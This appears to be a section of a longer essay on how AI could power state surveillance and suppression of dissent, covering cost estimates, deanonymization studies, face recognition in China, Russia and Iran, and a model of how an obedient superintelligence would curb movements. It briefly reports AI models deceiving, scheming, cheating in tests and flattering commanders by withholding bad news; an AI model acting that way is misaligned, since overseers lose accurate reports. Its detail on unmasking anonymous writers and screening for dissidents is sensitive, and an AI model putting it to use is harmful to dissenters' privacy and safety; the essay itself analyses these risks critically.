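Until recently, states collected far more than their staff could read. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, James Ball (2026) recalls that the NSA spent billions of dollars on mass collection, yet could show Congress little more than one case the system had helped to catch, an $8,500 donation to the Somali terror group al-Shabab. Ball, who worked on the Snowden reporting for the *Guardian*, thinks AI has removed this limit.

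Older software could search for keywords, but people could avoid those by choosing other words. A search for "meeting" would have missed enslaved worshippers who announced one by singing "Steal Away to Jesus". A language model can process a whole conversation, and an officer can ask it in plain English whether anybody seems to be arranging to meet. Vision models allow similar questions about pictures. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, cites a study in which ChatGPT-4, now an old model, classified political tweets better than expert human coders.

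Ball concludes that total surveillance is now "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone". The budget is the easier part to check.

### The price of reading everything

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimated what it would cost to process the output of every security camera in the United States. Patel, a podcaster, was writing after the Pentagon blacklisted the AI company Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Models charge by the token, a chunk of text or image; a token of English text is about three-quarters of a word. His sum works like this:

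1. A camera that supplies one frame every ten seconds produces about 3.15 million frames a year.
2. At 1,000 tokens a frame, that makes 3.15 billion tokens.
3. At 10 cents per million tokens, his price for a good open-source model, each camera costs $315 a year.
4. A hundred million cameras cost $31.5 billion, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

Guards would cost far more. If each guard watched ten screens and worked 1,800 hours a year, covering the same cameras would take about 49 million guards.

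Patel's figure leaves out the cost of the text the model writes in reply and the cost of collecting the images. Many cameras belong to shops and households that share no network. One frame every ten seconds can show who was in a street but may miss a steward handing over a pamphlet.

Speech is much cheaper to process than video. Matthias Mehl and colleagues recorded students and estimated in 2007 that they spoke about 16,000 words a day, or a little over 20,000 tokens. If all 340 million Americans spoke 20,000 tokens a day, processing the resulting 2.5 quadrillion or so tokens a year would cost about $250 million at Patel's price. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost extra. Many of the earlier movements began in living rooms, and no government has a microphone in every living room.

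A cheap model can read text once for ten cents per million tokens. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, paid about $27 to have a leading model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judge 1,000 documents averaging 751 words and explain its judgements. At that rate, judging everything Americans say this carefully would cost about $71 billion a year. A sensible agency would have the cheap model screen everything and send only the most suspicious 1 per cent to the better one, for roughly $960 million a year.

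Patel also claims that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year, but gives no source. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that such prices had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, so his rate was near the bottom of the recent range. The fastest falls may not last. By 2030, the camera bill would drop to about $3 million if prices kept falling tenfold a year, about $390 million if they fell threefold, and about $2 billion if they only halved. The US government requested a little over $100 billion for intelligence in the 2025 fiscal year, so it could probably pay this bill under any of these assumptions.

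### Naming anonymous writers

Reading a message helps the police only if they can find out who wrote it. Three teams tested how often AI models could identify the writer. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave models with web search a summary of a person's posts, with names and links removed. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, did something similar with interview transcripts. Desai and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and no web search, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

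| Test | Web search | Correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum (Lermen and colleagues) | Yes | 67% |
| 33 scientists in redacted interviews (Lermen and colleagues) | Yes | 27%, judged by hand |
| 822 invented interviews based on real people (Wen and Li) | Yes | 47–48% for the best models |
| 1,250 real redacted interviews (Wen and Li) | Yes | 3.4% verified |
| 15,136 unpublished reviews of scientific papers (Desai and colleagues) | No | 55% for the best model |
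| Recent Reddit comments (Desai and colleagues) | No | 31% for the best model, usernames only |

The highest figures come from people who were unusually easy to find. The Hacker News users had all linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and Lermen and colleagues warn that these users may have shared more than a careful pseudonymous writer would. Wen and Li built their invented interviews around people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The 3.4 per cent rate for real interviews is closer to the risk an ordinary person faces, but it is probably an underestimate. Nobody knows who the other interviewees were, so some correct guesses may have gone unverified.

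AI models identify authors far more often when those authors have published a lot online. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model in Desai and colleagues' tests, named the account behind 69 per cent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year, but its success rate was 0.4 per cent for users it rated as completely unfamiliar. Another model, Opus 5.5, could not name the author of any of the 91 stories by writers it did not know. A samizdat typist who had never published anything would have been safe from this method, but Gorbanevskaya, a poet, might not have been. Short texts are also harder to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14 per cent of stories under 500 words and 43 per cent of those over 4,000.

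When Lermen and colleagues tried to match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, they found 55 per cent of the matches among 89,000 candidates and 68 per cent among 1,000, with nine in ten guesses correct in both cases. Police can often narrow the search to a few hundred suspects, and they can seize letters and phones. In their web-search test, the researchers spent between $1 and $4 on each profile. At that rate, a police force could investigate 100,000 anonymous accounts for at most $400,000.

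The models' reported confidence is also a fairly good guide to when they are likely to be wrong. When Fable 5.2 reported at least 25 per cent confidence, it named the right person 87 per cent of the time. For the six strongest searching systems that Wen and Li tested, 89 to 97 per cent of the high-confidence answers were correct. An agency that cared about accuracy could act only on those answers.

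The usual precautions don't help much. Wen and Li used software to mask the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of transcripts that models could identify, and at least one model still identified 85 per cent of the transcripts. Replacing true details with false ones halved the average success rate, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. In tests by Desai and colleagues, rewriting a text with AI gave only partial protection because the subject matter still pointed to the author.

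In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a few film ratings per person. The agents identified 79 per cent of the people, compared with 56 per cent for an older matching method.

### Guessing what people have not said

A government might also want to find people who hold a forbidden opinion but have never stated it. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell Republicans from Democrats using posts on subjects other than politics. The results are F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, and random guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.80 on Reddit and 0.69 on the debating site Debate.org when many posts by the same person were combined, but only slightly above 0.6 on a single piece of writing. Posts about religion or economics revealed more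 than posts about sport or music.

The Reddit result probably overstates the software's accuracy, because the researchers chose users whom other members of strongly partisan forums had applauded. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. Accuracy was much lower with weaker evidence. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a study in Australia, a model given only the advertisements people were shown guessed their preferred party correctly 42 per cent of the time, still well above the study's baselines.

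Software that is about 80 per cent accurate would be of limited use for finding people with a rare opinion. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of a million hold a banned view, and the software correctly classifies 80 per cent of those who hold it and 80 per cent of those who don't. It would flag 800 of the 1,000, along with 199,800 other people, so only about one flagged person in 250 would hold the view. No ordinary police force could interview 200,000 people, but an automated second check would cost at most about $800,000 at the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues spent. A government willing to punish innocent people could skip the second check, though it would frighten many more people than necessary.

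### Face recognition and protest in China

A tool's accuracy is weak evidence of whether it reduces dissent. The most careful evidence on its effect comes from China, where local police have bought face-recognition software since the early 2010s. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of police purchases with news-based records of local unrest. The data cover 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

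The economists first showed that police bought more face-recognition software in the three months after unrest. A simple comparison would therefore be misleading, since places with more software would also have more protest. To get round this, they used the weather, which the police cannot control. Some weather makes protest more likely, especially when people are already protesting elsewhere in the country. If face recognition works, the same weather should produce less unrest in places that already have a lot of the software.

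In prefectures (the administrative level below provinces) where the stock of police face recognition software was one standard deviation higher, the effect of protest-prone weather on protest was about a quarter smaller. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect was about half as large. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference, as one would expect if the difficulty was analyzing footage rather than collecting it. Software bought by other parts of government made no difference either, so the result probably isn't due to prefectures with more police software being richer or better run.

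A year after buying the software, the police also recruited fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

The estimate is uncertain. In the simplest analysis it is significant only at the 10 per cent level, although it becomes firmer once the economists control for population. The police also chose where to buy the software, so places with more of it could differ in ways that using weather data does not correct for. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Their records cover protests, demands and threats of every kind, and people who protest over unpaid wages seldom belong to a dissenting moral movement. Even so, software much weaker than today's reduced unrest noticeably, though much of it remained.

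Surveillance can also change whom a government arrests. The political scientist Xu Xu argued in 2021 that a dictator who cannot identify his opponents must keep the whole population content, for example through public services. Once he can identify them, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they received new digital surveillance systems. Arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose, while the provision of public goods fell. In the recruitment model, such systems raise the exposure rate for the few people who matter most to a movement, an effect that may not show up in a count of protests.

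The heaviest use of AI monitoring has been in Xinjiang, the home of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. According to Barez, Friend and colleagues, in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform there combines data from cameras, wifi and police checkpoints to flag people as risky. An enormous workforce of officials followed up on these flags by visiting homes, questioning families and deciding whom to send to the camps, where by many estimates a million or more people were held from 2017.

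### Chinese churches since 2018

Stricter regulations took effect in China in February 2018 and reduced official tolerance of house churches. That spring the authorities told Zion Church, one of the largest in Beijing, to install surveillance cameras in its hall. It refused, and officials shut the church in September. In December police in Chengdu detained more than a hundred members of another well-known congregation, Early Rain Covenant Church. A court later sentenced its pastor, Wang Yi, to nine years in prison.

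Zion moved its sermons online and divided its members into small groups that met in homes and restaurants, and it grew as a result. By press accounts it had several thousand regular worshippers in dozens of cities by 2025, compared with about 1,500 in Beijing before the closure. The state could monitor the internet platforms Zion used, and after March 2022 its online worship was plainly illegal because new rules banned online religious services without a licence. In October 2025 police detained the pastor, Jin Mingri, and about thirty other leaders and staff in several cities at once. Many of them were later formally arrested on suspicion of illegally using information networks.

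Zion lasted seven years after its closure. Hiding can't explain much of that, because a church that broadcasts sermons to thousands of strangers is easy to find. The police could presumably have acted earlier, much as the KGB could have arrested the Chronicle's editors in 1968. Digital records probably helped the police find leaders in different cities and arrest them together. Such records make a cell structure less useful, because the company that carries the calls can link groups whose members may not know of each other.

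Ordinary people still supply a lot of the information. In 2019 the city of Guangzhou offered rewards of up to 10,000 yuan for tips about illegal religious groups. Neighbourhood officials visit homes, and landlords come under pressure to evict congregations. If a group meets in a flat, brings no phones and sings quietly, a camera records little more than a few visitors, so a suspicious neighbour may still be a greater danger than the camera.

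### Russia's "extremist movement"

On 30 November 2023 Russia's Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT public movement" extremist. No organisation of that name existed, so the police could largely decide who belonged to it. Organisers face up to ten years in prison. Displaying a rainbow flag can bring a fine or up to fifteen days in jail, and a second offence can mean prison.

The authorities have mostly used old methods. Within two days of the ruling, police raided gay clubs in Moscow and photographed customers' documents. The first criminal case, in March 2024, followed a raid on a bar in Orenburg in which members of a nationalist group accompanied the police. Andrei Kotov, who ran a travel agency for gay men, died in custody that December while awaiting trial. In 2025 investigators turned to publishers of novels with gay characters. None of these people was hard to find, because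 the bars had addresses, the agency had a website, and the books were on sale.

Automated reading could make the most difference with old posts. Russian courts have fined people for rainbow images still on their social media pages, some of them posted before the ruling. An officer checking accounts by hand will find only a few such images, but a model could check every public account in the country. Barez and colleagues report that groups linked to the Russian state already use automated monitoring to suppress opposition posts, often within minutes.

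Russia has used cameras more extensively against people who oppose the war in Ukraine. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and reported in 2023 that face recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, many of them stopped in the Moscow metro. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares the system used there, Sfera, with five others in countries including the United States and Britain. It found that staff often ignored the rules meant to keep a human check on the software. If so, officials who are supposed to decide whether to act may simply be approving whatever the software flags.

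Some Russian gay-rights work has survived by moving abroad. The St Petersburg group Coming Out relocated its staff and continued to advise people in Russia over the internet. The same kind of refuge helped the abolitionists, and the internet makes it much easier to use. But online contact also leaves records that can reveal who asked for help if the encryption fails or someone seizes a phone.

### Dissent in full view

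Heavy digital monitoring has not stopped people from protesting in large numbers. In November 2022 a fire in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people, and many Chinese blamed the strict Covid lockdown for trapping them. Crowds, some holding up blank sheets of paper, gathered in places full of cameras in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. The police were slow to respond on the first nights. Within days they were calling and visiting people whose phones had been near the protests, and they later detained some participants. The government abandoned most of its Covid controls in December.

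Surveillance failed to predict or prevent the protests, much as the Stasi had failed to predict from its files who would march in Leipzig, but it was very good at identifying protesters afterwards. They got the policy they wanted, but those among them who had hoped to start a lasting movement were too exposed to continue.

Iran is a clearer example of a moral view surviving. After Mahsa Amini died in police custody in September 2022, many women stopped obeying the law that requires them to cover their hair in public. In 2023 the police announced that they would use street cameras to identify unveiled women. They texted warnings to car owners, impounded cars, and later gave approved citizens an app for reporting offenders. Parliament passed a much harsher law, but the government shelved it in December 2024, apparently because it feared more unrest.

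Women in Tehran continued to appear bareheaded in large numbers. Bare heads are easy to detect without sophisticated software, and the state could identify many of the women. But it could not easily punish them all, and each woman who went uncovered made it a little safer for the next. Iranian women were already numerous enough for this before the state turned cameras on them, whereas a few hundred people who share a dissenting view would be too few.

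## What an obedient superintelligence would change at each step of suppression

The Chinese, Russian and Iranian police had AI that could recognise a face or find a banned phrase, but people still did most of the work that followed. An obedient superintelligence might take over nearly all of that work. This analysis assumes that the system is far more capable than any person, that it does what its commanders order, and that the commanders want to stop dissent.

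No obedient superintelligence exists. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes something close to one, which he calls "powerful AI". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and would run as millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further.

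Obedience is the most doubtful assumption. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. AI agents lack the emotions that bind people to a ruler, and a ruler cannot punish them, so their "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty. Amodei reports that AI models have deceived, schemed and cheated in tests. But a ruler needs a system that follows orders, whether or not it feels loyal, and one without fear or ambition would lack some of the usual motives for betrayal. A disobedient system might not help dissenters either, though they have most to fear from an obedient one.

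### Collecting information

Past states relied on people nearby to collect information. A postmaster saw only what passed through his office, and a slave patrol could not hear what was said in a swamp it did not visit. Amodei thinks sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and read all electronic communications. It might also listen to conversations held in person, if its operators could build or commandeer enough recording devices. Most living rooms already contain a phone with a microphone. Encryption would not protect someone whose phone was compromised, because the phone has to decrypt messages to display them. Governments already use spyware of this kind against selected people, but nobody has shown that it would work on a whole population.

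Some places would still have no sensors. A group could leave its phones at home and meet in a wood, much as Peter Randolph's friends met in the swamp. But if street cameras showed the same twelve people going out every Thursday evening without their phones, the pattern alone would be suspicious. The group would be safer if many other people also went out without phones.

Amodei imagines drones that follow every citizen, leaving nowhere to hide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates in a passage on weapons that an insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. Following people would be harder than attacking them once, because the drones would have to recharge, survive bad weather and send back recordings for years.

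### Reading what the state collects

The limit that staffing puts on surveillance is already disappearing. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) noted that sifting large collections of data had once required millions of analysts, and warned that language models could identify political dissent at scale. A large state could now afford to have models read a country's conversations, so a superintelligence would matter more for understanding what people meant than for reading more of what they said.

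Censors still have trouble with meaning. Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that AI tools on Chinese platforms scan content first and human reviewers judge the ambiguous cases. He describes people inventing puns and near-homophones faster than the software learns them, and concludes that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read".

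The political scientist Eddie Yang calls a related difficulty the "authoritarian data problem". Repression makes people hide their opinions, which leaves censorship software with fewer examples of dissent to learn from. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) reports that Yang tested this by scoring ten million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. He found that bias from self-censorship could cripple such systems. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang argues that better algorithms, more computing power or more data will not be enough to solve the problem.

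The argument that repression deprives censors of information is convincing for software that learns to match new posts to old ones, but less so for a system that can work out what something means from its context. When protesters held up blank sheets of paper in 2022, censorship software had nothing to match, but people in Shanghai understood at once because they knew about the fire, the lockdowns and the censorship. A system that understood the situation as well as an ordinary passer-by would not need a thousand earlier examples. Repression could still deprive it of information if people stopped expressing a view altogether, even to their friends.

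Rulers also receive inaccurate information from their own officials. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that Chinese officials hide unrest when their superiors want stability and exaggerate threats when they want vigilance. A superintelligence reading the original recordings could bypass these officials. But it might also distort information, since present models often flatter their users, and a commander who disliked bad news could end up with a system that withheld it.

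### Identifying people who never speak

Amodei thinks it may be "frighteningly plausible" for powerful AI to compile a complete list of a government's critics, including people who never openly reveal their views in what they say or do. This goes far beyond what current systems have demonstrated. Models can guess the party preferences of talkative, strongly partisan Americans fairly well, but a government would be looking for rare opinions among people who are trying to hide them.

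Even a much more accurate test would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 34,000 of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, are dissidents, and that a test correctly flags 99 per cent of dissidents and correctly clears 99 per cent of everybody else. It would flag 33,660 dissidents and about 3.4 million other people, so only about 1 per cent of those flagged would be dissidents.

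Anastasopoulos and Lian use the same proportion, one dissident in ten thousand, to argue that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". A government that flags people readily will punish many innocent people and make new enemies. If it demands stronger evidence, it will miss real opponents. They argue that better AI can shift this trade-off but not remove it. Schneier similarly estimated that, even with an unrealistically accurate system for detecting terrorism, the police would have to investigate 27 million possible plots a day to find one real plot a month.

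A machine could check each flagged person again, which no police force could do. Doctors also use repeated tests for rare diseases, and *Bayesian Updating and Sequential Testing* (2020) presents them as a way to overcome the limits of a single screening test. The table assumes that each later check is also 99 per cent accurate and that its errors are independent of those in the other checks.

| Check | Dissidents still flagged | Other people still flagged | Share who are dissidents |
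|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33,660 | 3,399,660 | 1% |
| Second | 33,323 | 33,997 | 49% |
| Third | 32,990 | 340 | 99% |

The three checks would miss about 1,000 dissidents and wrongly flag 340 people. The second and third would examine about 3.5 million profiles in total. At $4 each, the top of the range that Lermen and colleagues paid to investigate anonymous accounts, this would cost about $14 million. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that some errors would remain, but the large number of false alarms comes from stopping after one test, or from giving the later tests to human staff, who would take far too long.

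This reply is weakest in assuming that the checks make independent errors. A historian who reads banned pamphlets for her work may look like a dissident every time the system checks her reading. Suppose that one in ten of the people wrongly flagged at first, about 340,000, would be wrongly flagged by every later check too. After three checks they would still be on the list, and only about 9 per cent of the people on it would be dissidents. To clear them, the system would need a different kind of evidence, such as what the historian tells her sister in private, which a superintelligence with access to her phone could probably get.

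If two people read, buy and say the same things, and only one of them privately thinks a law unjust, no system, however intelligent, could use those records to tell them apart. The commanders would need new evidence, perhaps from questioning everybody. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that researchers are testing AI for lie detection. Decius's officials could check only that a villager had eaten the sacrificial meat, whereas a reliable lie detector would also show whether he believed in the gods. Nobody has built a reliable one, and a superintelligence might not be able to either, since people are often unsure what they believe.

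### Deciding what counts as dissent

Trajan told his governors not to look for Christians, and the KGB often preferred a warning to a trial. A superintelligence could let its commanders act against dissenters with fewer resources and less embarrassment, though it would not make them crueller. Amodei expects it to serve as a "virtual Bismarck", an adviser on strategy. Such an adviser could find quiet ways to deal with an opponent whose trial would attract attention. Rulers who held back only because they feared bad publicity would then have less reason to do so.

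The commanders also have to tell the system what to look for, which is easy only for views they already know and impossible for moral ideas that nobody has had yet. Suppose a Roman emperor had owned a superintelligence and ordered it to report everybody who refused to worship the gods. It would have found the Christians but ignored a farmer who thought nobody should own slaves, because the emperor had not thought to forbid that opinion.

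A commander could give a more general order, such as "report anything I would object to". The system would then have to predict his reaction to ideas he has never encountered, and this could fail in several ways.

- **His reaction may depend on when the system imagines asking him.** He might dislike an idea at first and accept it after hearing the argument. If the system goes by his first reaction, it will report harmless jokes and useful inventions too. If it goes by his considered opinion, it may let through ideas that would have persuaded him.
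- **A dangerous idea may start out looking harmless.** Slave owners wanted slaves to attend church, and enslaved preachers used the same Bible to argue that slavery was wrong. To catch this at the start, the system would have to predict what people would eventually make of an approved book.
- **He cannot read all the reports.** If each of 340 million people did just one thing a year that he might dislike, he would receive about 930,000 reports a day. He would have to let the system decide, and he would seldom learn when it had misjudged him.
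- **Several commanders may disagree.** East Germany's leaders were divided in October 1989. A system serving such a group would need to know whose objections counted, and might have to report one commander to another.

A superintelligence would probably handle most ordinary cases well, because a perceptive assistant can often guess what annoys an employer. It would have the most difficulty with moral ideas that are really new, which matter most to Marlinspike's argument.

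The commanders could avoid the problem by banning whatever they had not approved. Soviet law took this approach when it required congregations to register. An order to report every unapproved gathering of more than five people does not depend on predicting what future dissent will look like. But such a ban would also stop new businesses, clubs and friendships from forming. That would probably do serious harm to a state that depended on its people's work, but the commanders might not care if AI did most of the work. *Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that such an economy would leave more citizens redundant and disaffected, so the state might also have more people to suppress.

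Even if the commanders failed to foresee an idea, the people who held it might not be safe for long. The commanders could store every conversation and search the recordings once they learned what to look for. The state could then have a complete record of what people said while their opinion was still permitted. The inquisitors at Toulouse also questioned villagers about evenings ten or twenty years earlier, but they had to rely on memory. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites a study of Hong Kong Twitter users who removed old posts and deleted or restricted their accounts after a new national security law. These steps would not help if the state already had copies.

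### Acting without human enforcers

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, credits the fall of the Berlin Wall to border guards who refused to shoot, which is too simple because the guards had no clear orders that night and Moscow kept its troops in their barracks. But even clear orders would have mattered less if nobody had been willing to carry them out. Feldstein, in *Artificial intelligence and digital repression global challenges to governance*, lists help with this loyalty problem among the main advantages that AI offers autocrats. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an automated army and police force that would suppress any uprising on command. A dictator with such a force would no longer need to keep generals and officials content.

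Human enforcers do not always refuse orders to suppress protests. In January 2026 millions of Iranians joined protests in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. They present the protests as evidence against the power of surveillance technology, because cameras did not keep people at home. The case also shows that a state that fails to prevent protests can still defeat them by force if its soldiers obey. Obedient robots would let rulers do the same even if their soldiers might refuse.

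Large-scale physical enforcement without people is still conjecture. Law cites an estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. He says it is unclear whether AI has reduced the overall cost. Robots would need factories, fuel and repairs. A crowd of a million would still be harder to deal with than a hundred people in separate flats.

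Some actions need no physical force. After microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing long life and organ transplants in September 2025, a WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about immortality. Nobody arrested him, but by his account, which Law repeats, the message vanished from his phone while staying on his computer, and the colleague never received it. A more capable system could block messages expressing an unfamiliar idea, or delay a message until the meeting it announced was over, and the people involved might blame a bad connection.

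Artificial friends would be a greater change. Each Stasi informer had to be a person, and Vera Wollenberger's husband could inform on only as many people as he knew. A superintelligence could keep up millions of friendships by text and voice, remember everything and wait years before asking a dangerous question. Several invented people could vouch for one another, which would defeat the rule that a newcomer needs an introduction. Software companions already exist, but there is no good public evidence that any government has used them to find dissenters on a large scale. A cautious group could admit only people its members had known in person for years, but it would then reach far fewer people.

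Commanders might also try to change people's minds. Amodei fears that AI agents that got to know people over years could essentially brainwash many of them, perhaps most, into any desired ideology. His evidence is that some people today form romantic attachments to chatbots or develop delusions while using them. These cases show that a few people are very susceptible, but they are weak evidence about everyone else. Citizens who knew who controlled the agent might discount its advice, as many Soviet citizens learned to do with their newspapers. But the commanders would not need to convert everyone. Whenever a dissenter approached someone, it could be enough to give that person a good reason to say no.

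### What this does to recruitment

These changes affect three numbers in the earlier recruitment model: the share of approaches that succeed (q), the chance that an approach exposes the recruiter (d), and the number of other members lost with each exposure (m). In the starting case, each member makes up to 40 approaches, q is 5 per cent, d is 1 per cent and m is zero, so R, the reproduction number, is 1.66. The table changes one thing at a time. All the sizes are invented.

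| Change | Evidence today | New values | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system notices and identifies more recruiters | Software reads and identifies well where people leave records; full coverage is conjecture | d = 5% | 0.87 |
| Stored calls and messages reveal a recruiter's contacts | Police already do this with seized phones | m = 3 | 1.01 |
| Tailored persuasion makes listeners refuse | Conjecture at this strength | q = 3% | 0.99 |
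| Three approaches in a hundred go to artificial friends, who always inform | Conjecture | d = 4.0%, q = 4.85% | 0.98 |

Each artificial friend exposes a recruiter and also uses up an approach that might have won over a real person. Three in a hundred would be enough to stop this movement from growing.

Smaller changes can have the same effect in combination. The movement would keep growing if d rose only to 2 per cent, if each exposure led to the loss of one other member, or if q fell to 4 per cent, but all three changes together would reduce R to about 0.80. Forecasters who assessed each technology separately could therefore find none of them decisive and still be wrong about the combined effect.

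In the model, the commanders would also need little resolve. Suppose the system has a 90 per cent success rate at each of three steps, collecting, reading and identifying, and carries out 80 per cent of the punishments they order. If they act against one identified recruiter in twenty, d is about 2.9 per cent and R is 1.19, so the movement still grows. If they act against one in ten, R falls to 0.78 and the movement shrinks. Growth stops when they act against about 7 per cent. Past governments that spared most of the dissenters they identified often failed to stop them, but a government with this system could spare nine in ten and still shrink the movement.

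These figures apply only to a view the system already has orders to report. For any other view, d is close to zero and R is 2, so a movement of 100 people would have 6,300 members after five rounds. If the commanders then noticed it and searched their stored recordings, they could probably identify most of them within days. They would still have to decide what to do about these people, some of whom might be their own relatives or advisers.

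## Whether new moral views could still form and spread

How commanders treated a movement would depend on their policy as well as on what their superintelligence could find. They might only watch, and leave dissenters alone even after identifying them. They might watch and punish, so that people could still break a rule but would be penalized afterwards. Or they might watch and pre-empt, stopping an act before it happened, for example by blocking a message or having an artificial friend talk somebody out of going to a meeting. A real government would probably mix these policies, but they have quite different effects on how a moral view forms, spreads and wins.

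Governments can also drift from one policy to another, as they do in a fictional story in *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* (Re, 2016). Most of the essay is a speech that an engineer gives in 2031 about "the Watcher", a machine that reports nearly every crime. To prevent serious crimes, legislators in the story create "warning sign" offences, which are minor acts that people tend to commit on the way to serious ones. Some states, for example, make it illegal to carry ammunition more than a mile without registering the trip online. A government could treat an unregistered meeting the same way.

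### Forming a view

If Marlinspike is right that people learn what to want from practice, perfect enforcement would stop some views before anybody held them, unless a lawful substitute for the practice existed. Practice matters much more for some views than for others. Someone who has never met a gay couple has little evidence about whether their life together does any harm. But enslaved Americans didn't need to live in freedom before they could think slavery wrong, and stricter enforcement gave them more reason to think so. Perfect enforcement would therefore do much more to prevent views that defend a forbidden way of life than views that condemn a rule for what it does to the people under it.

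Lawful substitutes are also common. People can look at other countries, at the past, or at arrangements close to the forbidden one, as Minnesotans could look at same-sex couples who lived together before they could marry. The best reply is that perfect surveillance might leave fewer of these substitutes. Re expects a "regulatory renaissance", in which legislators ban conduct that nobody could previously detect. Lawmakers in his story propose offences for spending time with drug users, deceiving friends and failing to brush one's teeth. The examples are comic, but Re makes the general point in his own voice at the end of the essay. As the law covers more of private life, people have fewer lawful alternatives to learn from, and a single world government would remove the foreign examples too.

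A superintelligence might make up for some of this by predicting how an untried way of life would turn out. Nobody knows yet whether its predictions could replace experience. Even if they could, the commanders would decide who saw them.

New moral views would probably keep forming, because people can think without doing anything a camera could record. They can also hide their disagreement, as many East Germans did. But a view that people keep to themselves may not last. Suppose 40 in 100 people privately believe a law is unjust, but are so careful that only half as many people in each generation learn the view from their parents. After three generations, 5 in 100 hold it, and the share keeps shrinking. If another 2 in 100 work it out for themselves in each generation, the share settles at 4 in 100 instead. A secret moral view can therefore survive at a low level for a very long time, provided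 that ordinary experience keeps leading new people to it.

Technology might eventually be able to control private thought. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a religious believer who alters his own mind, and then his children's, to make a change of belief much less likely. Nobody can do this yet. If it became possible, a government that used it on everyone could stop forbidden views from forming and would have little need for surveillance. So the survival of private dissent depends mainly on whether this technology becomes possible, and on the commanders' wishes only if it does.

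### Spreading it

If commanders watch but remove nobody, R in the recruitment model stays at 2 unless fear lowers it. If fear reduced both the number of approaches and the success rate by a tenth, R would be 1.62. Both would have to fall by about 30 per cent to bring R just below one. The drop in reading that researchers could reasonably attribute to Snowden's disclosures was closer to a tenth. People might also become less afraid as they noticed that nothing happened to anyone, though a sensible dissenter would remember that the recordings will still exist if the policy changes.

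Punishing recruiters can stop a movement with far fewer interventions than blocking their approaches. An arrested recruiter makes no more approaches, so in the model, removing the recruiter after one approach in 25 is enough to bring R down to one. If the system only blocks an approach, the recruiter can try again the next day, so the system has to block half of all approaches to get the same result. That might be easy for a system that controls everybody's phone, but much harder for one that has to interrupt a conversation in a kitchen. However, blocking a message creates no martyr, and the sender may never learn that anyone interfered.

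A movement is easier to suppress early on, when it has few members. The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argues in *The totalitarian threat* that totalitarian governments wanted such radical changes in people's behavior that only harsh threats could bring them about. They made the threats credible by carrying them out on a massive scale, and also punished people who merely seemed likely to cause trouble later. A government certain to find every offender could probably make its threats credible with far fewer punishments, so it might look milder than Stalin's while leaving dissenters less room to act.

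In *Into the darkness*, the philosopher Chris Bertram (2026) describes how AI could stop dissent from spreading. People who resist have to find each other, plan and argue, and he expects AI to analyse all of this as it happens and send the police. He doubts that a few brave people could still hide a regime's victims, as some did in Nazi Germany, because extra people in a basement would change the readings from the building's smart devices. He also thinks dissenters could not leave to live by their own rules, as enslaved people who escaped once did in Maroon communities beyond their owners' reach, because states now control all land.

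Bertram describes well what the machines might do, but assumes that the people in charge would want to use them this way. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives a reason to doubt this. Authoritarian governments usually restrict ideas because they depend on soldiers, officials and workers who might come to believe them. If loyal AI systems did all the essential work, the population could not threaten the government no matter how many people changed their minds, and there would be "little or no reason" to stop ideas from spreading.

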